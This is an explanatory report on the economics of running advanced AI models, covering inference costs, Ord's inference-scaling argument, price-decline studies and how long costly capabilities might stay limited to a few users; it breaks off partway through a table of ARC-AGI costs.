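# Who Gets to Use Human-Level AI If It Is Expensive to Run

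## What it costs to run an AI system and why the cost limits its use

Human-level AI means an AI system that can do most of a skilled person's mental work about as well as that person. The definition doesn't include cost, so a system could qualify whether an hour of its work cost a few cents or several thousand dollars.

If a human-level AI system cost a few cents an hour to run, nearly anyone with an internet connection could use it. At several thousand dollars an hour, its only users for some time might be the company that built it, a few rich firms and the governments of powerful states. They would then be the first to gain any economic or military advantage it brought.

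Human-level AI will probably not arrive on a single date, because abilities come unevenly. Tom Davidson, a researcher writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of mental tasks as a landscape and AI as a tide that covers the low ground first (Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). The tasks AI masters first are not always the ones people expect. General-purpose models could excel at complex work and still fail at counting objects, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Whether AI is worth its cost therefore varies by job and depends on what a person would charge for the same work. A system that costs $100 an hour to run is much cheaper than a patent lawyer but too expensive for a firm that wants its invoices checked.

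### Training, inference and the price of a token

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. A developer trains one through a long computation in which the model predicts pieces of text and a program adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the predictions improve. Running the model is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it. The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and it usually writes them one after another.

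By the standard approximations in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training takes about six per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model on ten trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating thirty trillion tokens with it. The developer pays for training more or less once, but pays for inference, or running the model, as long as anybody uses it. Inference accounted for 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, according to a figure cited in the same paper. Across the industry, the total cost of running models has since come to rival or exceed the cost of training them, according to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025).

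Arithmetic is only part of what a token costs. The chip also has to read the weights out of its memory, and it has to do this again for every token. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the slower of the two steps sets the cost:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and 2N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the bytes of memory each one takes, B is the bytes the chip can read per second, and C is the operations it can perform per second. The batch size b is the number of requests the chip serves at the same time, and the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch.

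A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes. Imagine a chip that can hold the whole model, read 3 trillion bytes a second and perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, is about that fast but has less memory, so a real service would divide the model among several. With one user, each token takes 0.047 seconds of reading and 0.00014 seconds of arithmetic, so the processors are idle almost all the time. With about 330 users, the two steps take equally long, and each token costs about 1/330 as much. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate that Erdil assumes, a million tokens cost about $26 with one user and about 8 cents with 330. Actual prices in 2024 were in between. The fastest service on Nvidia chips charged about 90 cents per million tokens for the output of Llama 3 70B, a model of this size whose weights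 anyone may download.

A model with few users is expensive for each of them because there are too few requests to fill a batch, the group of requests that the hardware processes together. A ministry or firm that insists on a private copy pays the whole cost itself, while a large public service spreads that cost over hundreds of customers.

Faster service also costs more. An operator can produce each token sooner by dividing a model among more chips, until the delay in passing results between chips cancels the gain. In a simplified form of Erdil's model, the fastest service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Tokens late in a long chain of reasoning also cost more than early ones, because the AI has to relate each new token to those before it.

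### From tokens to instances

For the question of who gets to use human-level AI, the natural unit is larger than a token. An instance is one running copy of a model doing one stream of work, much as one employee would. (Engineers also use the word for the group of chips that holds a copy of the weights, and one such group may serve hundreds of streams.) The basic arithmetic is a division:

number of instances = available computing capacity / capacity per instance

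The table shows how many instances someone who owns a million chips could run if they used the chips for nothing else, and what each instance would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

| Chips per instance | Instances on one million chips | Rent per hour of work | Rent for a 2,000-hour work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 million | $0.20 | $400 |
| 10 | 100,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $4 million |

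If each instance needs a tenth of a chip, the fleet is equivalent to the workforce of a mid-sized country, and a student could afford an instance. At ten chips, an instance costs about as much as an office worker in a rich country. At 1,000 chips, only 1,000 instances are available at any price. Running around the clock, they could work as many hours in a year as about 4,400 people, which is a lot of labor for one laboratory but very little for an economy.

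Several factors move an instance down the table by increasing the number of chips it needs, and their effects multiply. A model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the capacity for each token. The system may also write out ten times as much reasoning before it acts, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call sequential inference scaling. In parallel inference scaling, it makes many separate attempts at a problem and picks the best one or takes a majority vote. If all three increased tenfold and the system had to keep the same pace of work, it would go from needing a tenth of a chip to needing 100 chips.

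The other number in the division, available capacity, is open to dispute. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a near-synonym for human-level AI) its developer could run, assuming that they would run on the computers that had trained it. One commenter objected that a company with the only such system could turn computing power directly into revenue, so it would outbid everyone else for rented computers until its model ran on most of the world's chips. Another replied that customers must first decide to buy, and that the rented computers are already under contract. The objection seems right about where an unregulated market would end up, but the reply seems right about the first months, when a high running cost would matter most.

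### Why running costs once looked negligible

Until a few years ago, several people who had done this arithmetic expected the outcome in the top row of the table or a better one. Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might advance is the most explicit example. His best guess was that training an AGI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that running one would take 10¹⁶ operations per second. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds, so running an AGI for a work-year would take 7.2 × 10²² operations. Training it would take about 1.4 × 10¹³ times as many.

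On those numbers, scarcity seems unlikely. Computers that finished the training in about four months would perform 10²⁹ operations per second, enough to run Davidson's figure of ten trillion copies at once. He concluded that computing power for running models was "rarely a bottleneck" to automation. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he also compared the cost with a wage. A standard estimate puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that much computing cost about $10 an hour at the chip rental prices of the time.

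Others reached similar conclusions. In a 2022 passage quoted by a commenter on *Counting AGIs*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that whoever created the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought it 75 percent likely that a single high-end gaming card could run such a system. But he assumed that people had already spent a few years making the system more efficient, and this report is about those years.

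The abundance of AI copies in Davidson's model comes mostly from the enormous training run. The largest run by mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so he was assuming that human-level AI would take more than eleven orders of magnitude more, and that the world would have built the computers to do it. If less training is enough, fewer computers will be available to run copies when it ends. In a more cautious example, he set training at 10³² operations, and a tenth of the training computers could still run 100 million copies. At 10²⁸ operations, all of them together could run only 100,000. Davidson noted that below this level there might be too few copies to speed up research much. A footnote to the $10 estimate in the *Takeoff speeds report* adds that heavy demand could drive up the price of chips, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, with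 the price falling later.

Inference scaling has made that last reservation much harder to set aside. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes how developers got better results from finished models by spending more computation on each task, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. The computation required rises steeply, because accuracy tends to grow with its logarithm. If ten times the computation adds ten points to a test score, the next ten points take a hundred times the original amount. Extra computation at this stage can also substitute for training. Davidson anticipated this, and suggested that giving a model 100 times as long to think might make up for a training run ten times too small for AGI. He took this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, since he thought computing power for running models would be plentiful.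 It also means that the first system to reach human level may do so in its most expensive form, an argument that the philosopher Toby Ord has since developed. This trade alone would not make instances scarce, since it takes only three orders of magnitude off a gap of thirteen, but it would if the training run were also much smaller. With 10²⁸ operations of training and 100 times Davidson's figure for the computation needed to run the model, the computers that trained it could run about 1,000 instances (the bottom row of the table). How long the number would stay that low depends on how fast the price of a given ability falls, and in recent years it has fallen fast.

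### Four reasons why few people may have a model

Cost is only one reason a model may be limited to a few users, and outsiders have difficulty telling which reason applies.

When price is the obstacle, the seller will serve anyone who pays, but most people can't afford it or don't think the work is worth the money. This kind of exclusion is a matter of degree. An instance that costs $2,000 an hour is too expensive to use as a daily assistant, but a small firm can still buy an hour to answer a question worth $10,000 to it. Price becomes less of an obstacle as chips get cheaper and models get more efficient.

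A shortage of capacity can shut out people who are willing to pay the posted price, through waiting lists, usage caps and slow service. This can happen even with a cheap model, for example if a hundred million people want to use it at the same moment and there is only capacity for ten million instances. The seller may respond by raising the price until the queue disappears. The shortage then looks like a high running cost, although each token takes no more chip time than before.

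Unlike cost limits, safety and security limits do not go away when a customer offers more money or when running costs fall. A developer or a government may withhold a model because it fears that users would break into computer networks or make weapons with it, or that a rival would steal the weights. Lower running costs may even strengthen the case for refusing access, because they also make misuse cheaper.

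The remaining reason is commercial choice. A developer that could serve the public safely and profitably might still expect to gain more by keeping the model for its own research, selling only to large customers, or preventing competitors from studying its output. The price can also be a commercial choice. When several companies sell the same open-weight model, competition keeps the price near the cost. For the two Llama models that Erdil examined, the price appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A company that alone has the best model is under no such pressure, so a high price is weak evidence that its model is expensive to run.

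All four causes can contribute to one decision. A developer may have a model that is expensive to run, few spare chips, a real worry about hacking, and researchers who want the machines. If it opens the model to fifty selected firms, the reason it announces may not be the main one. One way to identify the obstacle is to ask what would have let a fifty-first firm in. If a larger payment would have been enough, the obstacle was price, or a shortage that the developer was rationing by price. If the firm would have had to wait for a new data center, the obstacle was capacity. If neither money nor chips would have helped, running costs do not explain the exclusion.

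## The theoretical argument that high running costs narrow access

Davidson expected plenty of AI copies because he expected enormous training runs. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, considered what would happen if developers reached human level by using the extra computation each time someone runs the model, instead of during training. He concluded that running the first human-level systems might cost more than employing the people they could replace, and that users with more money would get better work out of them. He published the argument in February 2025 as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and revised it that October for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

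### From more inference to fewer users

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the long first stage of training. Late that year, news outlets reported that leading companies had gained little from going far beyond the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, perhaps because high-quality text was running out. Ord acknowledged in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that people disputed this account. Shortly before those reports, OpenAI had announced o1, a model that scored higher on a hard mathematics test when it used more computation on each problem. Ord calls this use of computation inference at deployment, and his argument applies only to the extent that further gains come from it rather than from pre-training.

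To compare the two kinds of spending, Ord writes the computation that a model uses over its lifetime roughly as

total computation = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, d is the number of requests, and I is the number of tokens the model generates for each request. Post-training is the later stage in which the developer refines the model's behavior. Multiplying I by ten makes each request ten times as expensive. Scaling pre-training tenfold makes each request about three times as expensive, because developers usually enlarge the model along with the training text.

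Increasing inference also improves a model less than increasing pre-training by the same factor. The February version gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much pre-training. To match a tenfold increase in pre-training, a developer would then need about 27 times as much inference. Each request would cost 27 times as much, compared with three times as much if the developer increased pre-training instead. The difference is a factor of eight or nine, close to the factor of ten that Ord gave in the interview.

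Ord calculates that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference compute at deployment, the same chips can serve only 1 percent as many tasks. That is correct relative to the same model before the increase. But Ord compares the model using more inference with an equally capable one that was improved through pre-training instead. The pre-trained model would be larger and use about five times as much compute per token, so his own approximations give about 5 percent. He notes that the loss could also take the form of slower work instead of fewer copies of the model.

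In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagined that human-level work required two more model generations, each with a hundred times the pre-training of the last. If developers got the same ability from inference instead, a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. At $1 an hour, far below human wages, companies would deploy the system everywhere and use the profits to rent chips for more copies. At $10,000 an hour, that cycle wouldn't start, and the system might change very little at first. Ord saw some benefit in this, since researchers and governments could examine the system before it transformed the economy. He suggested that even at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly might be worth paying for.

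The last step of the argument doesn't depend on wage levels. For a while, $20 a month bought the best AI system in the world, and even a billionaire couldn't buy a better one. Ord compared this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Once a model does better work with more computation, a richer user can buy better answers from the same model. So access could become unequal even if human-level AI were cheap, because richer people could pay for AI above human level.

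### What Ord changed in the October version

Ord kept all of these steps in October, and most of the hedges he added concern other consequences of inference scaling. He added "somewhat" to his February claim that it would reduce the value of stolen or freely downloadable weights. Several laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to regulate. In February he described inference scaling as "breaking" that strategy, but in October he wrote that it would only "complicate" it, since the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training.

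Two other changes do affect the argument about access. First, Ord dropped the rule of thumb. He kept the broader range he had also given in February, in which ten times the inference can be worth three to ten times the pre-training, but warned that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Second, in eight months he raised the level at which he imagined pre-training stalling from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is a good reason to treat the stall as an assumption.

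He was no more certain about wages in October than in February, writing in both versions that there "may" be a period when human-level AI costs more than human labor. But he became firmer about unequal access. In the February version he predicted that users with more money would "likely" be able to get better answers, and in the October version he declared that the era of similar service for everyone was over.

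### Why there could be more suppliers but fewer users

Ord also expected inference scaling to open the industry to more companies. Selling access to a language model has been a lot like selling software, where development is expensive and each extra customer costs little. The company with the most customers can charge the least, so only a few companies survive. If most of the cost is in running the model, the business becomes more like making hammers, as Ord put it in the interview. Most of the money goes into making each hammer rather than designing it.

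Suppose a large company performs 100 million tasks a year and a small one performs 10 million, and each must recover $100 million in development costs. If a task costs 10 cents to run, the total cost per task is $1.10 for the large company and $10.10 for the small one, which has little chance of competing. If a task costs $100 to run, the totals are $101 and $110, and the small company can survive by being slightly better at something.

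But the lowest price for a task is now about 90 times as high. Competition can eliminate a seller's markup but not the $100 cost of computing, so fewer people may be able to afford a task even as the number of suppliers grows.

Inference can also be spread across many data centers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so developers want them in one place, but separate requests can run in separate places. An operator can therefore look for electricity at many sites, and more companies can supply the computing. Ord added in October that governments would find it harder to control who gets AI by monitoring data centers, restricting chip exports or making computing providers check their customers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues see more room for such checks, because a model that needs a lot of inference may force its users to rent from cloud companies. Both effects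 seem plausible, because many small data centers are harder to watch than one large one, and someone who needs 1,000 chips can't run the model at home.

Supply might spread less than Ord suggests. A small service has trouble filling the batches of requests that make tokens cheap. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that operating models also takes capital. Firms that can reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance have an advantage, and revenue from their better models then pays for the next round of construction. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin suggested that profits would move to chipmakers. Ord agreed, noting that one company dominated the market for the most powerful chips. The result could be more companies selling AI that all depend on the same few suppliers of computing.

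### If developers spend the extra inference on training

Developers can also use the extra inference themselves to train the next model. They let a model work on problems for a long time, keep the best results, and train a new model to produce similar results in less time. Training one model to imitate a more expensive one is called distillation. If it succeeds, the developer pays for the extra inference once, and users get the improvement at a low running cost.

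Ord's example of how far this can go is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the program much stronger and much more expensive to run. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle for 40 days. The final program had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts game results from the difference between two players' ratings. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone, without search, reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

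So distillation had made professional play very cheap, but the cheap version still couldn't compete with the expensive one. By the standard Elo formula, a 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. If language models behaved the same way, many people could afford human-level work, but those who could also pay for heavy inference would still beat them at anything competitive.

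When Ord wrote, it was uncertain whether the full cycle works for language models. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a company succeed with it, and that this "should give pause." A single round of distillation is much better established. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, describes how developers train smaller, cheaper models on the written reasoning of larger ones.

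Lower running costs would not necessarily give everyone access at the same time. A developer that distills an expensive system into a cheap one has the expensive system first, and can use it before anyone else knows it exists. Ord reads the EU's AI Act as counting inference used in training toward its computation threshold, but requiring oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. A company could therefore improve its best model a great deal in private. Lower prices would not give outsiders access to a model that its developer keeps secret or chooses not to release.

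Ord said in the interview that he worried less about rich customers buying better service on the open market than about a company, or its home government, spending a million times the usual inference on a task important to itself. One such task would use about as much computation as a million ordinary requests, so an outsider who tracked only total computation might not notice it. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

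### How long extra inference keeps helping

More inference gives rich users an advantage only while it keeps improving the results. Ord accepted that many techniques reach a plateau, after which further spending achieves nothing. Developers have to train a model to stay coherent through longer reasoning before it can make good use of more computation. They had been making progress on this, and OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

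*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the UK AI Security Institute, measured where the plateaus are. The study gave models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the study's limit.

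| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt, usual → study's limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |

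All ten models in the study were still improving at 50 million tokens on its 71 hacking exercises. Someone with medical questions like those in HealthBench would gain almost nothing from a huge budget, but someone looking for ways into a computer network might gain a lot.

The gains in the table probably overstate what a customer would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A customer who can't recognize the right answer gets less for the money. This fits Ord's view that extra inference helps most with work that someone can check, such as mathematics and programming. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two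 problems. Still, the two oldest models' scores on those problems leveled off early, while the newer models' scores generally kept improving. If that pattern continues, rich users will be able to usefully spend more money.

A large advantage today may shrink later. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared the best models with those available to a user whose budget per token never grows. They assumed that technical progress lets this user run a model nine times as large each year. The most efficient way to train a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the computation, so the user soon catches up with companies that increase their spending every year. The leaders' advantage is temporary, and most people can then run a model that is about as good.

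That calculation holds the budget per token fixed, but Ord's concern is the number of tokens. A user who can afford a million tokens of the best model is still at a disadvantage if the best answer takes a hundred million. Gundlach and colleagues address long reasoning separately. They assume that inference can substitute for training and expect it to have the same diminishing returns.

The same research group later showed that the conclusion depends on what people value. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write performance as a function P of computation C. One developer's effective computation grows by a factor of b each year and another's by a smaller factor a. The gap closes in the long run if

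P(bᵗ × C) − P(aᵗ × C) → 0 as the number of years t grows.

The gap always closes when performance has an upper limit, like a test score that can't exceed 100 percent. Without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which itself grows extremely slowly.

Their example is two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so once a cheap model is right nearly every time, a better one adds little value. The other wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible, so a more expensive model can stay ahead indefinitely. The choice of measure can matter even for a single task. If a cheap system succeeds 99 percent of the time and an expensive one 99.9 percent, their success rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the cheap one fails ten times as often.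 That difference matters little for drafting letters but a great deal for running a factory.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to inference budgets and find that the gap usually closes, since most of the available evidence is test scores with an upper limit. But they exclude winner-take-all contests, where even a tiny lead can be decisive. They also leave open what happens when a rich user spends money on more tasks instead of more inference per task. This may be the most important case for human-level AI, because a firm with 1,000 instances has an advantage over a firm with one even if all the instances are equally good.

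### Cheap versions and occasional use

Ordinary users can keep what they had even if access to the best AI narrows. Scaling up pre-training makes every request more expensive, but an operator can adjust the amount of inference to the task. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. A user who can't afford the larger amount can still use the same model with less inference, and may be no worse off than if developers had never learned to scale inference. The user is worse off only compared with a world in which the same ability had come from pre-training, or if rich users take so many chips that the cheap service gets worse.

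Spending less on a model can also buy much more work per dollar. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates what AI agents cost for each hour a human would need to do the same task. Every model has a "sweet spot," a task length at which this hourly cost is lowest. For xAI's Grok 4, the lowest cost was about 40 cents an hour, compared with $13 for tasks near the limit of what the model could do. A buyer with little money could pay the lower rate by dividing a project into shorter tasks, if the project allows it.

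Expensive versions may also earn sellers less than cheaper ones. Ord reasoned that if a company offers a version at ten times the price and fewer than a tenth of its customers choose it, that version brings in less revenue than the cheaper one. If a fifth of them choose it, revenue doubles, and a version at a hundred times the original price could double it again. The share of customers who choose expensive versions therefore determines how much of the industry's computing goes to a few rich customers.

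Even a $2,000 attempt that succeeds only half the time is worth buying if success is worth more than $4,000, and many small firms have a few problems that valuable. So high running costs limit how often firms use the system more than they shut firms out completely. A small engineering firm might buy one design review a year, while a large competitor has the system review every design.

This weakens the argument for firms more than for individuals. A firm can pay for an expensive answer out of what the answer earns, but a poor person with a rare disease may be unable to pay for a diagnosis, even if it matters more to them than a design matters to a company. Occasional purchases are also a poor substitute for continuous use in ongoing work such as scientific research or network defense. The developer is in the best position because, by Ord's arithmetic, it could let a model generate trillions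 of tokens on a single question before the expense became noticeable next to the cost of training.

All of these comparisons use the running cost at a single point in time. Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so a task costing $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. Ord had himself allowed for falling prices in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he described new groups of users coming in as the price of an hour of work fell from $10,000 to $5,000 and then to $1,000. But he warned that the decline would reach a floor at some point, and could stall while the system was still too expensive for almost all tasks.

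## What price data show about frontier models

Epoch AI roughly estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of five to ten a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found the same range using the largest collection of such prices they knew of. They also found that running the best model of the day had become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends affect how long a human-level system would stay too expensive for ordinary buyers.

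### Pricing a whole test instead of a token

Gundlach and colleagues took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models and the companies that serve them. They used the lowest price for each model at each date from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, to get the cost of running the whole test on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). A model counts more than once if its price changed, so GPQA-Diamond has 138 data points for 93 models, AIME has 109 data points, and SWE-bench Verified has only 21 for 19 models.

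They priced whole tests because newer models often write far more tokens per question, so the bill can rise even when each token is cheaper. The bill can also fall when each token costs more, as in Epoch AI's example of FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, for roughly a third of the cost. Each of its tokens must have cost about three times as much, so tracking only token prices would have shown an increase.

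The main calculation is a regression:

log(price of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × (time in years) + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. The number c is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score, and e⁻ᶜ is the factor by which the price falls each year. In their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer would have had little reason to choose it.

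| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

The result is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair and is the closest of the three benchmarks to paid work. Its interval includes 1, a value that would mean prices hadn't fallen.

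The rate of decline also varied widely around the averages. Prices fell by a factor of 31 per year among models in the top band of GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and designs that use only part of the model for each token may have helped the better models more. Alternatively, the weakest models may already have been so cheap that their prices had little room to fall.

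Some of the fall in price can't be repeated, because sellers can give up their profit margins only once. The price of the best-value open-weight models, which competition already keeps near cost, fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. For open and closed models together, the AIME factor was 11.7. Gundlach and colleagues think such gaps arise partly because competition forced sellers of closed models to accept thinner margins. Of the fall that remains, better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year and better algorithms for about 3.

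In *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had reported much faster price declines. They tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match an earlier one on six benchmarks, and found that it fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat its score at 12 cents per million.

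Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to their using whole tests, starting from a later date and including many more models. Epoch AI has since written that its older estimate "isn't ideal evidence," partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models. The slower estimate is therefore the better guide to a system that reaches human level by reasoning at length.

Both studies hold performance fixed. A buyer who always wants a current model saves much less, because the models at each price level keep improving. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means they fell by factors of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year.

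### Why the best model gets more expensive

The cost of running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen while prices fall because new record holders tend to use much more inference. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but raising the score by one percentage point takes a hundred times as much inference, so the record costs ten times as much. If the best available run costs $10 today, then at their rates the same score would cost $1 to $2 a year later, and the new record would cost $30 to $180.

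The estimate of the rise is based on few models, since only seven set records on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks. A comparison from 2026 gives a slower rise. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. That was 20 percent more than Fable 5, which had come out twelve weeks earlier. At that pace, the cost would rise about 2.2 times a year. But the new model used about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and if Anthropic hadn't cut one of its token prices, the cost would have been about $5.16, a rise of 64 percent.

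Some of frontier models' progress came from spending more to run them. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed, improvement on GPQA-Diamond was about half as fast. On the other two benchmarks, it slowed by less than a fifth.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), found larger shares by a different method. He compared an Anthropic model trained to reason at length with the older model he assumed it was built on. He estimated how much better the new model did with the same number of tokens and attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose 34 points, with 6 from better training and 28 from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 percent of the gain on GPQA-Diamond and 92 percent on the mock AIME.

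The two results for AIME seem to conflict, probably because they describe different stages. Ord looked at a gain that had just appeared in one company's models. Gundlach and colleagues looked at 19 months of models from many companies, long enough for developers to find cheaper ways to get the same scores. If so, new abilities tend to be expensive at first, as Ord argued, and then become much cheaper, as Epoch AI replied.

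### How long a capability stays exclusive

These rates give a rough length for the period of exclusive use, the time between the first use of a capability and the date when many others can afford it. Suppose a capability starts at k times what a buyer can pay, and its price falls by a factor f each year. After t years it costs k / fᵗ times the buyer's limit. The buyer can afford it when that ratio reaches 1, so

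t = ln k / ln f

Ord imagined a system that costs $10,000 an hour. If a buyer can pay $100 an hour, k is 100. The table gives the wait in years.

| Yearly fall in price (f) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 31 times | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If prices fall tenfold each year, a system that starts out ten times as expensive stays exclusive for only one more year. The rate of decline matters more than the starting price, and it is less certain. A human-level system would start in the top performance band, where prices have fallen fastest, but they might not keep falling that fast until the system becomes widely affordable.

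The formula assumes that developers keep releasing better frontier models. Developers make cheap models partly by distilling stronger ones, and sellers cut prices partly because rivals release something better. If progress stopped at human level and only chips kept improving, the price would fall by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the wait for k = 100 would be about 13 years.

The formula also assumes that the seller has enough chips to serve everyone who can pay, and that the buyer's budget stays the same. It covers only the time after the capability goes on sale. If the developer has already used the system privately for six months, those months add to its period of exclusive use.

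The calculation so far follows a single capability. If the cost of the best model also rises by a factor g each year, every new record starts with a larger k. Capabilities that arrive a year later then stay exclusive longer, by

ln g / ln f years

With g = 3 and f = 10, the wait grows by about half a year each year. If g and f are equal, it grows by a full year each year, and a buyer on a fixed budget advances at half the speed of the best models. That fits the GPQA-Diamond result, where progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast. The buyer would eventually get every capability but would keep falling further behind the best models. Gundlach and colleagues warn of a similar outcome, in which access to the best models narrows to people and organizations with large budgets.

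Growth at the upper end of the range can't last long, though. If the cost rose 18-fold each year, a task that costs $1 now would cost more than $100,000 in four years, and few tasks are worth that much.

### ARC-AGI costs from o3 to GPT-6

The ARC-AGI puzzle tests can be used to check the formula because ARC Prize, which runs them, often publishes costs along with scores. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

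The price data start in December 2024 with ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Using six samples per task, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of the tasks for $26 per task. With 1,024 samples per task, it solved 87.5 percent for $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task to solve them.

The series continues in The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, Knoop's (2025) *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

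| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
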